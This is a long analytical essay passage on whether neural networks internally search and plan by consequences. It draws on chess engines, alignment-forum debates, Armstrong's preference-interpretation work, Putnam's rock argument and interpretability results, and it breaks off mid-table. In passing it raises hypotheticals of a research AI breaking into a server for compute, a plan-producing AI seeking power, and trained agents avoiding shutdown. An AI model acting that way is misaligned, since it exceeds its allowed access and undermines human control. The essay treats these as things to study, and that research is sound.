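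Ruoss and colleagues say it plays without explicit search, meaning it doesn't explore a tree of future moves. But it does generate options, score each one and select the best, which is a search one move deep. A fourth version of the stepping program would do the same. Its table would store 300 scores, three for each pair, instead of 100 outputs, and the program would output the option with the smallest score. It would compute no predictions while running, but an engineer could change its choice by editing a score. It seems to be an optimizer under Hubinger and colleagues' definition, even though almost all the computation would be done beforehand.

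Whether the chess player is consequentialist also depends on whether we count the program around the network as part of it. The network only estimates the chance of winning for one move at a time, and the program compares these estimates. Together they choose moves by their predicted consequences, so the whole player is consequentialist even if the network alone isn't.

A chess program that relies on stored scores can fail to finish a game it has practically won. Ruoss and colleagues gave every forced checkmate a 100% chance of winning, so a mate in three and a mate in five get the same score. Their program may start on one mate and then switch to another, whereas a program that searched to the end of the game could tell the two apart. To address this, they used Stockfish when the top five moves all scored above 99%.

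Ruoss and colleagues also entered AlphaZero and Leela in the tournament with different amounts of search:

| Network | Move output only | Value output only | Tree search with 400 simulations |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 1777 | 1992 | 2470 |
| Leela | 2292 | 2418 | 2858 |

Networks that choose moves directly have since become much stronger. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) reports a rating of 2374 for a Leela network that picks its move in a single pass. This is 75 points above the player that Ruoss and colleagues built, and the new network uses less than a fiftieth of the computation per move. The older player still solves slightly more puzzles. When the new network scored every legal move instead, its rating rose to 2466 and its puzzle accuracy rose from 93.5% to 97.2%, so comparing options still helped.

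Much of these networks' strength comes from searches that other programs ran earlier. As Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026) explain in *Beyond Search-Imitation*, the Leela network learned to imitate how often a tree search had visited each move. They then trained it further on games against itself, with no tree search at any stage of this training, and raised its puzzle accuracy from 93.9% to 94.9%. They avoid the word "grandmaster" for such networks because the evidence comes from fast online games and matches between programs, and no one has tested the networks in slow games.

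This does not by itself refute the guess that a network would need to learn tree search to play chess well, because a network without a search program around it could still be searching between its layers. Researchers have found signs of look-ahead inside Leela's network, although *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) found that the network's later layers sometimes override the result of that look-ahead. The strongest programs still use explicit search. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) gives ratings of 3652 for Stockfish and 3444 for Leela as of April 19, 2026, on a list that is not comparable with the tournament ratings above.

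Chess programs also have no natural dividing point between storing answers and searching for them. The system in *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) plays at a rating of 1,658 when its network picks moves directly and at 3,251 with 100,000 searches per move. Its user can choose any number in between, and going from 10,000 to 100,000 adds only 137 points.

### From memorised plans to planning on the spot

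In an unfinished dialogue between the alignment researchers Jeremy Gillen and Matt MacDermott, Gillen describes a spectrum of algorithms. It runs from programs that repeat a memorised sequence of actions to programs that choose every action on the spot by working back from a target outcome. Programs in between have memorised more abstract patterns, which let them handle situations less like the ones they learned from.

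MacDermott accepts the spectrum but doubts that a system has a single place on it. The same AI could choose chess moves by looking ahead and tell jokes by repeating ones it has heard, regardless of their effect. It could also understand many things that it never uses when planning.

They disagree more seriously about capable systems. Gillen expects a system that can do original research to rely more on planning. MacDermott thinks learning is mostly *amortising* computation, which means doing it during training and storing the result. He thinks a more capable system may rely more on stored judgements and habits, because these combine into effective behaviour. Gillen replies that stored plans are least useful when a new obstacle appears. He mentions language models that are given an easy variation on a famous riddle and still produce the memorised kind of answer.

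Better stored knowledge can make a searching chess program stronger, and so can more search. Monroe and colleagues raised Leela's rating by over 100 points by putting a better network into the same engine. In *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess*, more search raised the rating by 1,593 points. A program's playing strength is therefore weak evidence of how much of its skill is stored.

MacDermott suggests that their disagreement may be about whether a language model would need more consequentialist algorithms inside it to become a competent consequentialist, or could become one by running the same sort of algorithms better. He compares two chess programs that both use tree search, one with a few hand-written scores and the other with excellent learned ones. The second plays far better and looks much more like it is pursuing a win, but he doesn't think it is any more consequentialist internally.

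That is a fair description of those two programs, but both already search. The example shows that a program that searches can become more competent without a change of algorithm. It doesn't show whether a system that doesn't search could become equally competent without starting to search.

Gillen doesn't regard this as the crux, because he considers the answer nearly true by definition. He counts any algorithm as consequentialist if it keeps steering toward an outcome despite new obstacles. He adds that this is "a bit more than a behavioral property", since an observer needs to know the system's history to be sure that it isn't repeating something it learned earlier.

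His test and Hubinger and colleagues' definition give different results even on the stepping program. If there is a wall at position 3, between the walker at 2 and its target at 4, all three versions output +1 forever, because none of them has any information about walls. The scoring version searches and the others don't, but it handles the wall no better than they do. Gillen wants to know how a system will handle situations it hasn't met, for instance whether a research AI would break into a server to get more computing power. Search helps with that only if the options and the world model are good enough.

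MacDermott adds that something other than an objective can determine what a search finds. If developers train an AI to do research in the style of one particular scientist, MacDermott expects this to change which ideas the AI considers, but not the standard by which it judges them. Similarly, deleting −1 from the list of options in the scoring version stops the walker from ever stepping left again, although none of its scores counts against that step.

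Gillen thinks nobody can yet say where in a future AI such a change would end up. He thinks the location matters because an AI that was a good researcher might notice that certain kinds of idea never occur to it and try to find them, but it would have no such reason to correct a preference that was part of its goal. If he is right, predicting what a system will do would require knowing how it produces its options and whether it can change that process, as well as knowing its objective.

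Language models can also plan in writing, by working through possibilities in the text they produce. *Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models* (2024) calls this internal planning and distinguishes it from search by a separate program that uses the model. The text is outside the network's weights and activations, but the network reads it before producing each new word. Gillen regards such written reasoning as another algorithm running on top of the model, and thinks this algorithm may handle new situations differently from the model itself. A system could therefore compare many plans even if its network compares nothing in a single pass.

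### Selection and control

Abram Demski, another alignment researcher, wrote *Selection vs Control* in response to Hubinger and colleagues' definition. He argues that people use "optimizer" for two things. In *selection*, a process can try out options, compare them and keep the best. In *control*, each action takes effect immediately, and the system has to continue from the result. Demski gives examples of the distinction but says he has no precise formal statement of it.

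One of his examples of control is a heat-seeking missile, which keeps turning towards more heat. *Control vs Selection*, an essay that builds on his, contrasts the missile with a device that could teleport its user to any point in space and back until she found the target. She could visit a thousand wrong places and still find the target, whereas the missile has only one flight in which to reach it.

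Demski points out that Hubinger and colleagues' definition covers selection but leaves out control. He agrees that bottle caps are nothing to worry about, but objects that the definition also excludes much more powerful things. The sign version shows how control can reach a target without search. With the walker at 0 and y = 4, it outputs +1 four times and then 0. If someone pushes the walker back to 1, it outputs +1 again until the walker returns to 4. It does this without ever representing the whole path.

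A system can also use selection to carry out control. A chess engine tries and undoes thousands of moves on an internal board before it plays one that it cannot take back. The scoring version compares three possible steps each time it runs, and the walker then takes one of them. Both systems can try out actions safely only because they have a world model to try them on, and their choices are only as good as that model's predictions.

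A controller without search can correct small errors indefinitely, but it does badly when the only route to the target starts by leading away from it. To get around a wall, for example, it would need a world model that includes the wall, multi-step options, and a way to compare them. The absence of search doesn't make a system safe, since a missile that only follows heat can still do great harm.

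### Whether the concept has a sharp edge

Hubinger and colleagues concede that there is "no general and precise definition" of an optimizer, and that this makes it hard to tell whether a given model is one. They assume that search is enough reason to expect a coherent objective, but say it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for one.

Two small simplifications turn the scoring version into the sign version. When y is larger than x, a step of −1 never scores best, so a programmer can leave it out and score only 0 and +1. But +1 always scores higher than 0 in that case, so she can stop scoring those too. If she does the same for the opposite case, the program only checks which number is larger. The boundary between search and stored answers is fairly clear in this program because we can count the options it scores at each stage. It is less clear in chess programs, which vary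 in how far they look ahead and how much of each score they have stored. In a trained network, even what counts as considering an option may be unclear.

A concept can be coherent without having a sharp boundary. Nobody can name the minute when evening becomes night, but noon is clearly different from midnight. The scoring version and the table version are also clearly different, and the difference matters in practice to anyone who wants to edit them. But vagueness is a problem for arguments that assume every network either is or isn't an optimizer. If MacDermott is right about how networks learn, many of them will be somewhere in the middle, and a yes or no would tell us little about them. We would learn more from how many options a network compares, how far ahead it predicts and how much it works out as it runs.

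There is a difficulty in the clearest case as well as at the edge. If the scoring version has a screen instead of a motor, it still computes three scores and picks the smallest, so it is still an optimizer by Hubinger and colleagues' definition, although it no longer chooses anything by its consequences.

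## What is left of a planner when the names are removed

The scoring version looks like a planner partly because of the words people use for its parts. A programmer might write it like this in Python, a common programming language:

```
def choose_step(position, target):
    def remaining_distance(step):
        predicted_position = position + step
        return abs(predicted_position - target)
    return min([-1, 0, 1], key=remaining_distance)
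```

Here `abs` gives the size of a number without its sign, and the last line returns whichever of −1, 0 and 1 has the smallest remaining distance. Most readers would say that this program predicts where each step leads and picks the one that ends nearest the target. The same program is harder to describe with meaningless names:

```
def f1(a, b):
    def f2(c):
        d = a + c
        return abs(d - b)
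    return min([-1, 0, 1], key=f2)
```

Both versions perform the same operations, and both return 1 for the inputs 2 and 4. But in the second it isn't obvious that d is a prediction or that b is a goal. The words `abs` and `min` remain because they name operations. Trying `min` on a few lists can confirm that it finds the smallest item, but no similar test would show whether d is a prediction.

A trained network is more like the planner without names, because nobody names its weights. If being internally consequentialist is a property of the network alone, it must be possible to find that property without the names.

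### Names that beg the question

The computer scientist Drew McDermott warned about such names in *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity* (1976). He called them "wishful mnemonics", and his examples included "UNDERSTAND" and "GOAL". Ireson-Paine, in a review also titled *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity*, describes them as names for what a programmer would like the program to do rather than what it does. Mitchell (2021), in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, quotes McDermott's view that a researcher who calls a program's main loop "UNDERSTAND" is "(until proven innocent) merely begging the question". McDermott suggested calling the loop "G0034" instead, then seeing whether the researcher could convince anyone that G0034 did some part of understanding.

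Mitchell finds the same habit in how people talk about AlphaGo, the Go-playing program from the AI company DeepMind. One of its creators said that AlphaGo's goal was to beat the best human players, and another said that it didn't think it would win until towards the end of a match. Mitchell accepts that such phrases may be shorthand, but she thinks they can mislead the public and influence how experts think about their own systems.

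The habit may be hard to avoid, because describing programs this way is much of what AI researchers do. *wishful mnemonics* (2023) reproduces a passage from the 1990s in which Phil Agre wrote that the field's practical purpose was to build systems "whose operation can be narrated using intentional vocabulary", such as planning and choosing. He did not think researchers were deliberately deceiving anyone. He thought they cared less about what a word really means than about finding a formal definition that let them build something the word seemed to fit.

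McDermott's remedy puts the burden of proof on whoever chose the name, but it doesn't show that the name is wrong. If a loop understands something, it still does after a programmer renames it G0034. Similarly, if the stepping program predicts anything, it does so in both versions above. The names were never good evidence, so we need to check whether the code contains any better evidence.

### What a critic shows

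Reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding some results, often creates components with suggestive names. In actor-critic training, the *actor* picks actions, and the *critic*, or value function, estimates how much reward is still to come. The training algorithm makes the actor more likely to repeat actions that turn out better than the critic estimated. Once training ends, the actor can run without the critic.

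In a forum thread about a claim that trained agents will tend to avoid shutdown, alignment researchers disagreed about whether a component like this shows what an agent values. One participant expected an agent's policy to diverge from its value function, and pointed to an earlier experiment in which it had. Another replied that this took a label too seriously, because the idea of a value function is useful for describing any agent that acts consistently with one, even if that function doesn't match the component its designers named the critic. They compared this to momentum, which obeys the same physical law even if somebody labels an object with the wrong momentum.

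The first participant answered that people can nearly always find a reward function that fits behaviour they have already seen. The objection was to the more specific claim that the network represents a reward function internally and maximises it. The participant who made the original claim then explained that they meant "representation" to include implicit representations of desired features, and that the conclusion about shutdown did not depend on an explicit reward function.

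The comparison with momentum is good where it concerns labels. But momentum is mass times velocity, so anyone can measure both and find that a label is wrong. For every policy there is some utility function that fits it, so finding one doesn't measure anything inside the agent. The reply is therefore a reason to describe agents by value functions, but not evidence that any particular agent uses one.

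Whether an agent uses its value function depends on how its parts are connected, which someone could check without knowing their names. The forum post *Is AlphaGo actually a consequentialist utility maximizer?* (faul sname, 2023) interprets AlphaGo's value network as an estimator of expected utility. The network estimates how likely a board position is to lead to a win, and AlphaGo's search uses these estimates to choose moves, so altering them would change how it plays. The critic in an actor-critic agent is also called a value function, but deleting it after training would not change how the agent acts.

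### Wanting as an interpretation

In *An algorithm with preferences*, the alignment researcher Stuart Armstrong distinguishes what an entity H does, what it is, and what it wants. "What H does" refers to its outputs and their effects on its environment. "What H is" refers to the algorithm it follows, which he writes as alH. "What H wants" refers to an interpretation that someone makes of what H does, and possibly of what it is, to construct a utility or reward function for it.

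Armstrong thinks researchers often overlook this interpretation because they start with an algorithm, alH(u), that already contains a variable u for the preferences of the entity H. An observer who knows how alH(u) behaves for each possible u can watch H and work out which u it has. But an observer who finds only the finished algorithm, with no separate u, has to split it into a part that chooses and a part that defines what is worth choosing. Armstrong writes this as finding an alHi and a ui such that alH = alHi(ui). The subscript i allows for more than one solution.

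Suppose a programmer builds the target 4 into the stepping program, so that x is its only input. One way to split it is to say that u is higher the closer the walker ends up to 4, and that the program picks the option with the highest u. But we could also say that u is higher the *farther* the walker ends up from 4, and that the program picks the option with the lowest u. On this interpretation the walker wants to get away from 4 and always makes the worst available choice. That sounds absurd, but it fits the code equally well. The code picks the smallest of three numbers, and whether small numbers are good is not part of it. (A theorem about pairs of planners and rewards makes this point in general.)

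In *Learning human preferences*, Armstrong draws an agent as a diagram of connected modules tagged "beliefs", "preferences" and "action selector", then erases the tags and asks how someone could put them back. Swapping the "beliefs" and "preferences" tags leaves the diagram unchanged, since both modules take in observations and feed the action selector. Someone could also treat both modules as channels that only pass information along, and count everything else as the action selector. Armstrong points out that favoring simple descriptions makes this worse, because the description with two channels can leave out where one module ends and the next begins. And if tags are only marks on a diagram, someone could tag a module with an unrelated word, such as "Tuna".

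Beliefs and preferences can be exchanged in the same way in the stepping program. For the inputs 2 and 4, we said that the walker is at 2, wants to reach 4 and steps right. We could instead say that it is at 4, wants to reach 2, and that the output +1 means a step to the left. This works for every pair of inputs. One objection is that the code computes a + c and never b − c, which would be the position after such a step. But a programmer could rewrite the code to compare b − c with a, which always gives the same score, and then the objection would apply to the original interpretation instead.

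Armstrong's answer is to require more of anything we call a preference. For example, preferences should change much more slowly than beliefs as new information arrives. Each requirement rules out some ways of assigning the tags, and he expects the number of plausible assignments to fall steeply as requirements are added. But he thinks people have to supply the requirements, because observing the agent can reveal at most its algorithm.

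One commenter wondered whether preferences need to be in the algorithm at all. Observers might calculate them from many of its parts, even if no step in the algorithm does. Someone replied that preferences are indeed a way of interpreting a robot, but that they might prove to be a natural way once someone had defined them well enough.

Armstrong's argument allows for facts about what an algorithm is, including whether it compares several options. Calling a system "internally consequentialist" is therefore partly a claim about its algorithm, namely that it selects its output from several candidates. The term also implies that the system selects by predicted consequences and prefers some of them, which is at least partly an interpretation.

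### Reordering the neurons

The neurons in a network have positions but no names, and it is easy to treat a phrase like "the seventh neuron" as a name. The small network, for example, outputs A − B − 1, where A is y − x + 1 and B is y − x − 1 (or 0 if negative).

An engineer can swap the two neurons, so that the first computes y − x − 1 and the second computes y − x + 1. She must also swap how the output uses them, so that it subtracts the first and adds the second. The output is then the same as before for every x and y. At x = 2 and y = 4, for example, the first neuron is now 1, the second is 3, and the output is still −1 + 3 − 1 = 1.

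The same exchange works for any two neurons in a layer of this kind, as long as each keeps its own constant, incoming weights and outgoing weights. A layer of 10 neurons can be arranged in any of 3,628,800 orders without changing the function the network computes. So if the seventh neuron represents a goal, that must be because of its connections rather than its position.

Any property of how a network computes should survive reordering, because every multiplication and addition in the original network has an exact counterpart in the reordered one, just in a different place. Replacing the stepping program with a lookup table also leaves the function unchanged, but the table has no counterpart to the step that adds a and c, so properties of how the program computes don't have to survive that replacement.

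Activations can also change size without affecting the output. If the engineer doubles everything that goes into neuron A and halves the weight on A in the output, A becomes 6 instead of 3 at x = 2 and y = 4, and the output is still 1. When y is larger than x, the original A equals the distance left after a step of −1, but the new A is twice that distance. A researcher looking for an exact match with the distance would find it only in the original network, although both networks give the same outputs.

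The scoring version keeps some of its structure after both renaming and reordering. It still computes three candidates, gives each a number, compares the numbers and outputs the candidate with the smallest number. But this structure doesn't show what the numbers measure.

### Changing one part at a time

We can learn more by changing the program than by only examining it. If some part of a program holds its target, changing that part alone should shift the outputs exactly as if only the target had changed. We call this the *separate-variation test*. A commenter on *Learning human preferences* gives an example of why such a part would be worth finding. When two hockey teams switch ends for the second period, the change is easy to describe if we treat each team's aim as separate from its skills and tactics, because the players do much the same things as before, but towards the other goal.

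Suppose again that the target is 4 and that x can be any whole number from 0 to 9. An engineer wants the walker to go to 7 instead. Later she also gives it the longer legs from the earlier example, which cover three places per step. The four devices that have appeared so far differ in what she has to do:

| Device | Move the target from 4 to 7 | Allow for steps of three places |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring version | Replace 4 with 7 | Replace x + k with x + 3k |
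| Sign version | Replace 4 with 7 | No part holds the step length |
| Small network | Add 3 to two constants | No part holds the step length |
| Table version | Rewrite four outputs | Rewrite two outputs |

The sign version passes the test for the target even though it doesn't search. Passing therefore shows that a program has a separate target, not that it compares options. To test whether the program also has a separate world model, the engineer has to vary the step length, and only the scoring version has a part for the step length.

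The small network shows how easily the test could miss a target. With a target of 4 built in, neuron A computes 5 − x and neuron B computes 3 − x. If the engineer changes only the 5 to an 8, the output at x = 2 is 6 − 1 − 1 = 4, which isn't one of the options. To change the target to 7, she has to add 3 to both constants. In a large network the target might be spread over thousands of weights, and a researcher who varied them one at a time would conclude that it wasn't there.

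But if she may change as many parts as she likes, the table passes too, since she can rewrite four of its outputs. It seems reasonable to require that she not do the program's computation herself in choosing the edit. She can add 3 to two constants without knowing which way the walker should go from any position, but to rewrite the table she has to work out the right step from 4, 5, 6 and 7. This is a difference of degree, and in a real network it may be hard to say how much of the computation she has done.

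The test separates real structure from some of the empty descriptions discussed earlier. The utility function that rewards a robot for exactly the twitches it makes fails the test because it doesn't correspond to any part that someone could vary. A critic that the actor no longer uses also fails, because changing it doesn't affect the actor's behavior.

But it can't distinguish a target from a belief about the current position. In the nameless program, adding 3 to b has the same effect as subtracting 3 from a, whatever the inputs. A walker whose target is three places farther right therefore behaves just like one that mistakenly believes it is three places farther left. A participant in another forum discussion raised the same difficulty about a simple network that learns not to bark because barking leads to a prod. Its weights do not seem to distinguish "barking causes a prod, which is bad"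 from "barking isn't as good".

Armstrong's requirement that preferences change slowly would help tell the target from the position, because a walker's position changes at every step while its target usually stays the same. But this difference is in the inputs the program receives over time. The code is the same whether the input *a* changes often or never.

### A decoder with the same code

The main objection to finding consequentialism in code without names is that a program can have all this structure without choosing anything for its effects. A decoder, for example, takes a damaged message and works out what was originally sent. Suppose a sender transmits either 000 or 111, and 101 arrives. The received message differs from 000 in two places and from 111 in one, so the decoder outputs 111. It scores each candidate and picks the one with the lowest score, but it doesn't pick 111 for the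 effects of outputting it.

The stepping program first computes where an option leads and then scores the result, whereas this decoder scores each candidate directly. A defender of the internal property might object to the comparison for that reason, but another decoder has both steps. Suppose a wire carries x volts when idle. A sender transmits one of three symbols, −1, 0 or +1, by changing the voltage by that amount, and interference may disturb the signal. The receiver measures y volts. For each symbol k, it computes x + k, the voltage it would have measured without interference, and it outputs the symbol whose voltage is closest to y.

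If the wire normally carries 2 volts, the three symbols would give 1, 2 and 3 volts. When the receiver measures 4 volts, the closest of these is 3, so it outputs +1. The nameless program does the same with the inputs 2 and 4, and the two devices can run identical code.

| Nameless program | Walker | Receiver |
|---|---|---|
| a | present position | normal voltage |
| b | position to reach | measured voltage |
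| c | possible step | symbol that the sender may have sent |
| d | position after the step | voltage if the sender sent that symbol |
| output | step to take | symbol that the sender probably sent |

The separate-variation test doesn't distinguish the two devices, because changing any part has the same effect on the outputs of both. For example, changing b gives the walker a new destination and the receiver a new measurement to explain, but their outputs change in the same way.

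The objection needs the premise that the receiver is not a consequentialist. The receiver does make a kind of prediction, since d is the voltage that should have followed if the sender had sent a certain symbol. But on Arbital's definition, a consequentialist's forecast is about something the system itself does, and the receiver's prediction is about what the sender did. The voltage has already arrived by the time the receiver produces its output, so no output can change it.

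The receiver's output affects whether the user gets the correct message, and engineers choose this decoding method because it makes few mistakes, provided that large disturbances are less common than small ones. But the receiver has no variable for whether this happens. If having such a consequence were enough to make it a consequentialist, any program that outputs its best estimate would be one too, including the comparison device, and the word would no longer pick out the systems that worry alignment researchers. The premise seems correct to me.

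A better reply is that the stepping program is too small to be a fair test, because real planners often look many steps ahead, repeatedly predicting one state from another. Some decoders do this too. In certain codes, each transmitted signal depends on several earlier symbols, so the decoder must track what state the sender's equipment would be in after each symbol. It compares whole sequences of symbols by adding up their mismatches with the received signal. Finding the best sequence is mathematically the same problem as finding the shortest route through a set of roads, and the same algorithm can solve both.

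Size helps more when a world model is so detailed that it fits hardly anything else. Suppose a program contains the street plan of a large city with all the names removed. With tens of thousands of junctions, the pattern of connections would probably match only one city, so a researcher could identify it. This supports Armstrong's expectation that few interpretations remain as requirements accumulate. Yet a program that plans a taxi's next trip and one that reconstructs its last trip from inaccurate position readings could contain the same street plan, and both could compare possible routes. How they score routes would be a clue, since a planner usually favors quick routes and the other program favors routes that fit the readings. It isn't proof, because a planner instructed to follow a series of points as closely as possible would also score routes by how well they fit those points.

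Perhaps a search concerns consequences when its candidates are plans. *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?* starts with a list of all possible plans, without assuming that any agent chooses or acts, and argues that the difficulty lies in choosing among them. One speaker in its dialogue guesses that an AI asked only for a plan to cure cancer would produce one that involves acquiring power in an unfriendly way. Such a plan could do harm if people carried it out, even if the AI had no motors or tools. This is a strong reply for plans in English, because the words describe actions and results to anyone who reads English. It doesn't help with the numbers −1, 0 and +1, which are steps only if someone or something treats them as steps. A network's inner candidates are probably more like those numbers than like sentences.

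Another forum commenter has suggested that a decision is consequentialist when its effect on some outcome explains why the system made it. This correctly classifies the walker as consequentialist and the receiver as not. The walker outputs +1 because +1 would take it closer to its target, while the receiver's output does not affect the voltage it is meant to match. But the explanation depends on what the output does in the world, which the code alone doesn't determine. If the suggestion is right, then, being consequentialist is not a property of the network alone.

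A defender could instead point to a conditional property inside the receiver's code, that it would choose steps by their predicted consequences if someone connected it in the right way. If an engineer connects the receiver's output to the walker's motor, and feeds the receiver the walker's position and destination instead of voltages, she gets a working walker without editing the code. The sign version would also steer the walker correctly, but without comparing predictions. Renaming and reordering the code don't remove this conditional property, and it could matter to anyone deciding whether to give a network control of new tools. But we learn little about a particular network from this property if nearly any system would have it under some choice of connections and meanings.

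## Whether any network can be read as any algorithm

Some philosophers have raised the same worry about computation in general, arguing that any physical object runs any program under a suitable reading. Researchers have since proved a similar result about neural networks. If every reading counts, a network can be internally consequentialist on one reading and not on another. So whether the question has an answer depends on which readings we rule out and whether we have a good reason to do so.

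### A rock that runs the stepping program

In *Representation and Reality* (1988), the philosopher Hilary Putnam argued that every ordinary open system realises every finite automaton. A finite automaton is an abstract machine with a limited number of states and rules about which state follows which. An open system is anything that its surroundings can affect, such as a rock. Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, sets out the argument before rejecting it. In outline:

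1. Radiation and gravity from a rock's surroundings keep changing it, so it is never in exactly the same total state twice.
2. We can therefore divide any period into intervals and know that no state from one interval will recur in another.
3. We may put these states into any groups we like and let each group stand for one state of the automaton.
4. With the right groups, the rock goes through the automaton's states in the right order, and each state causes the next.
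5. Anything that does this realises the automaton.

Putnam's example is an automaton that alternates between two states, A and B, from 12:00 to 12:07. He lets an object's states in the first, third, fifth and seventh minutes stand for A, and its states in the other minutes for B.

The same method works for the walker. If it starts at 0 and its target is 4, its positions over seven minutes are 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 4 and 4. We can read the rock as walking to 4 and stopping there if we let its states in the first minute stand for position 0, those in the second minute for position 1, and so on, with its states in the last three minutes all standing for position 4.

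The philosopher John Searle argued for a similar conclusion in less detail. He claimed that his wall runs the word processor WordStar under the right interpretation. He concluded that computation is not part of an object's physics and that an observer has to assign it.

### What the rock would have done

Chalmers accepts that the rock's states never repeat. He also doesn't object to strange groupings, because he knows of no objective way to separate natural states from unnatural ones. But he denies that each of the rock's states causes the next in the way a program requires. A system that implements a program would also have followed it from other states and in other conditions. If the walker had started at 9, it would have stepped to 8, but nothing in the rock stands for 9. And if the sun had come out at 12:02, the rock might have entered a state outside all the groups.

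In reply, Bishop (2002), in *Counterfactuals cannot count*, defends the weaker claim that, over a limited time, every open system goes through the same sequence of states as an automaton running a program. He is arguing against the idea that the brain's psychological states are states of a computation. Even if he is right, one sequence of states is little use to alignment researchers, who want to know what a network would do with inputs it has not received. A forum post, *Refuting Searle's wall, Putnam's rock, and Johnson's popcorn*, adds that a list of whole numbers could "implement" any program in this way, by matching the number N to the program's Nth step, but whoever does the matching has to work out every step first.

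Chalmers then shows that his own reply is not enough. Suppose the rock contains a clock, which goes through a fixed series of states whatever happens around it, and a dial, which stays wherever someone sets it. Each dial setting can stand for a different starting point of the walk, such as 0 or 9. The rock's states then match the walk that would have followed from any starting point, and the rock realises every automaton that takes no inputs.

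It is harder to argue that a rock realises an automaton with inputs, because a rock doesn't respond to inputs in the right way. For these automata, Putnam claimed only that any system with the right outputs for its inputs realises every automaton with the same inputs and outputs. Chalmers shows that this is true of any such system that also has a dial and keeps a record of its inputs. He imagines a machine that works out whether each number it receives is prime but always outputs 0. A machine that outputs 0 without doing the calculation would count as doing it if it had a dial and a record of its inputs. With the same additions, the table version of the stepping program would count as running the scoring version.

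Chalmers finds this counterintuitive and attributes it to the kind of automaton used, whose states have no internal structure. He proposes *combinatorial state automata*, whose states have several parts. Each part must correspond to a separate region of the physical system, and the regions must affect one another as the rules require for every combination of their states. The scoring version meets this condition if it stores its three scores in separate places in memory, since changing one score while leaving the others alone has the right effect on the output. The table version has no separate places for the scores.

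A false implementation of these automata is still logically possible, but it has to copy its whole state into every part at every step. With three parts, it would grow to about 5 × 10<sup>47</sup> times its original size after 100 steps. Chalmers would like to exclude such implementations too, perhaps by requiring one uniform mechanism behind each rule, but he leaves that for future work.

He concludes that whether a system implements a given automaton is an objective matter, even though one system can implement several. I think this answers Putnam and Searle well, but it settles only which computations a system runs. The walker and the receiver that decodes voltages have the same parts, which affect one another in the same way, so they implement the same automata.

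*A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) gives a different answer to Putnam. A wall does not produce independent outputs in response to different inputs, however we relabel its states, so it scores close to zero on the paper's measure of intelligence. This argument does not help with networks, because they do respond to their inputs.

### Any network, any algorithm

Researchers can test whether a network runs a particular algorithm by swapping parts of its activations between two runs. In the scoring version, for example, the score for +1 is 3 when x = 6 and y = 4. If we put that 3 into the run for x = 2 and y = 4, the scores change from 3, 2 and 1 to 3, 2 and 3, and the output changes from +1 to 0. If a network runs the same algorithm, some part of its activations should have the same effect when we move it from one run to the other. *Interchange intervention accuracy* is the proportion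 of swaps after which the network's output matches the algorithm's.

A score might be spread over many neurons. Researchers therefore use an *alignment map*, a reversible function that turns a layer's activations into a new set of numbers. They swap some of those numbers and then convert the result back into activations. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that if the map can be any reversible function, any algorithm fits any network that meets five assumptions:

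- The possible inputs are countable, as finite texts are.
- Every layer preserves all the information in the input.
- Every layer has some pattern of activations that leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to match the algorithm's steps.
- The network performs the task correctly.

For example, a large network might only check which of x and y is larger, while its middle layer still contains both numbers. An alignment map could recover x and y, compute the three scores and present them as parts of the layer. After a swap, the map could convert the new scores into activations that make the network output the option with the lowest score. The network would pass every test for the scoring version, even though the map computed the scores.

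The theorem doesn't cover the small network with neurons A and B, because A and B are both 0 whenever y is smaller than x, and x and y then can't be recovered from the middle layer. Sutter and colleagues think networks come close to preserving their inputs in practice, and prove that language models of the usual design almost certainly preserve them before training, if we ignore rounding.

Chalmers anticipated part of this problem. He required each part of an automaton to correspond to a separate region of the physical system because, if a mapping over the whole system can define each part, an automaton with parts is no harder to implement than one without. An unrestricted alignment map similarly defines each part of an algorithm in terms of a whole layer.

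Sutter and colleagues also ran experiments on language models with 31 million to 410 million weights. In one task, two people appear in a sentence, one of them gives something to the other, and the model has to name the recipient. The algorithm they tested has one inner variable, which records the order of the names. With a complex enough map, the algorithm fitted models of every size almost perfectly even before training, when their weights were random. The two smallest models never learned the task. Linear maps, which multiply activations by fixed numbers and add them up, came close to a perfect fit only on the fully trained model.

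These results depend on how the researchers test the map. Accuracy was low when they trained the map on one set of names and tested it on another. They accept that their proof relies on a kind of extreme overfitting and doesn't show that anyone could learn the map from limited data. But their maps did work on test examples outside the training data, so overfitting to individual examples can't fully explain the results.

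### Thousands of explanations for one small network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested whether simpler maps would leave a single explanation, as the result about unrestricted maps might suggest. They used networks small enough for them to list the candidate explanations. The first network computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. One algorithm for XOR checks that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1. Another checks whether only the first input is 1 and whether only the second is, and accepts either case.

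The network had two middle layers of three neurons each. Méloux and colleagues searched it in two ways:

- They looked for parts of the network that compute XOR by themselves, then for ways to interpret their neurons as logic gates. They found 85 such parts, with an average of about 536 interpretations each.
- They started with two algorithms and looked for neurons that matched their steps under every swap. Both algorithms fitted perfectly, and there were 159 ways to match them to the network.

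Larger networks had more explanations. As the number of neurons in each middle layer rose from two to five, the median count rose from 38 to 910,000 with the first method and from 8 to 3,700 with the second. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the count, but beyond four gates the change was no longer statistically significant. Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones. Its last few layers alone contained 3,209 parts that each reproduced those layers' output.

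These counts overstate the disagreement about which algorithm a network runs, because they treat the same algorithm in different neurons as two explanations. Méloux and colleagues consider such explanations incompatible because they imply different causal paths through the network. They also found that preferring simpler explanations still left more than one. They suggest that finding a single explanation may not matter if the aim is to predict or control a network.

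If every acceptable explanation of a network included comparing options by their predicted results, the network would be internally consequentialist whichever explanation was right. Having several explanations would matter here only if they differed on this point. We can't learn from the XOR networks how often explanations would agree on it, because none of their explanations involves a prediction.

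### Opposite goals, same steps

The stepping program has two readings that agree about prediction but disagree about the goal. On the first, it predicts that option k leads to x + k and picks the option that ends nearest y. On the second, it predicts that option k leads to x − k and picks the option that ends farthest from y. For x = 2 and y = 4:

| Option k | Seeking y: distance from x + k to y | Avoiding y: distance from x − k to y |
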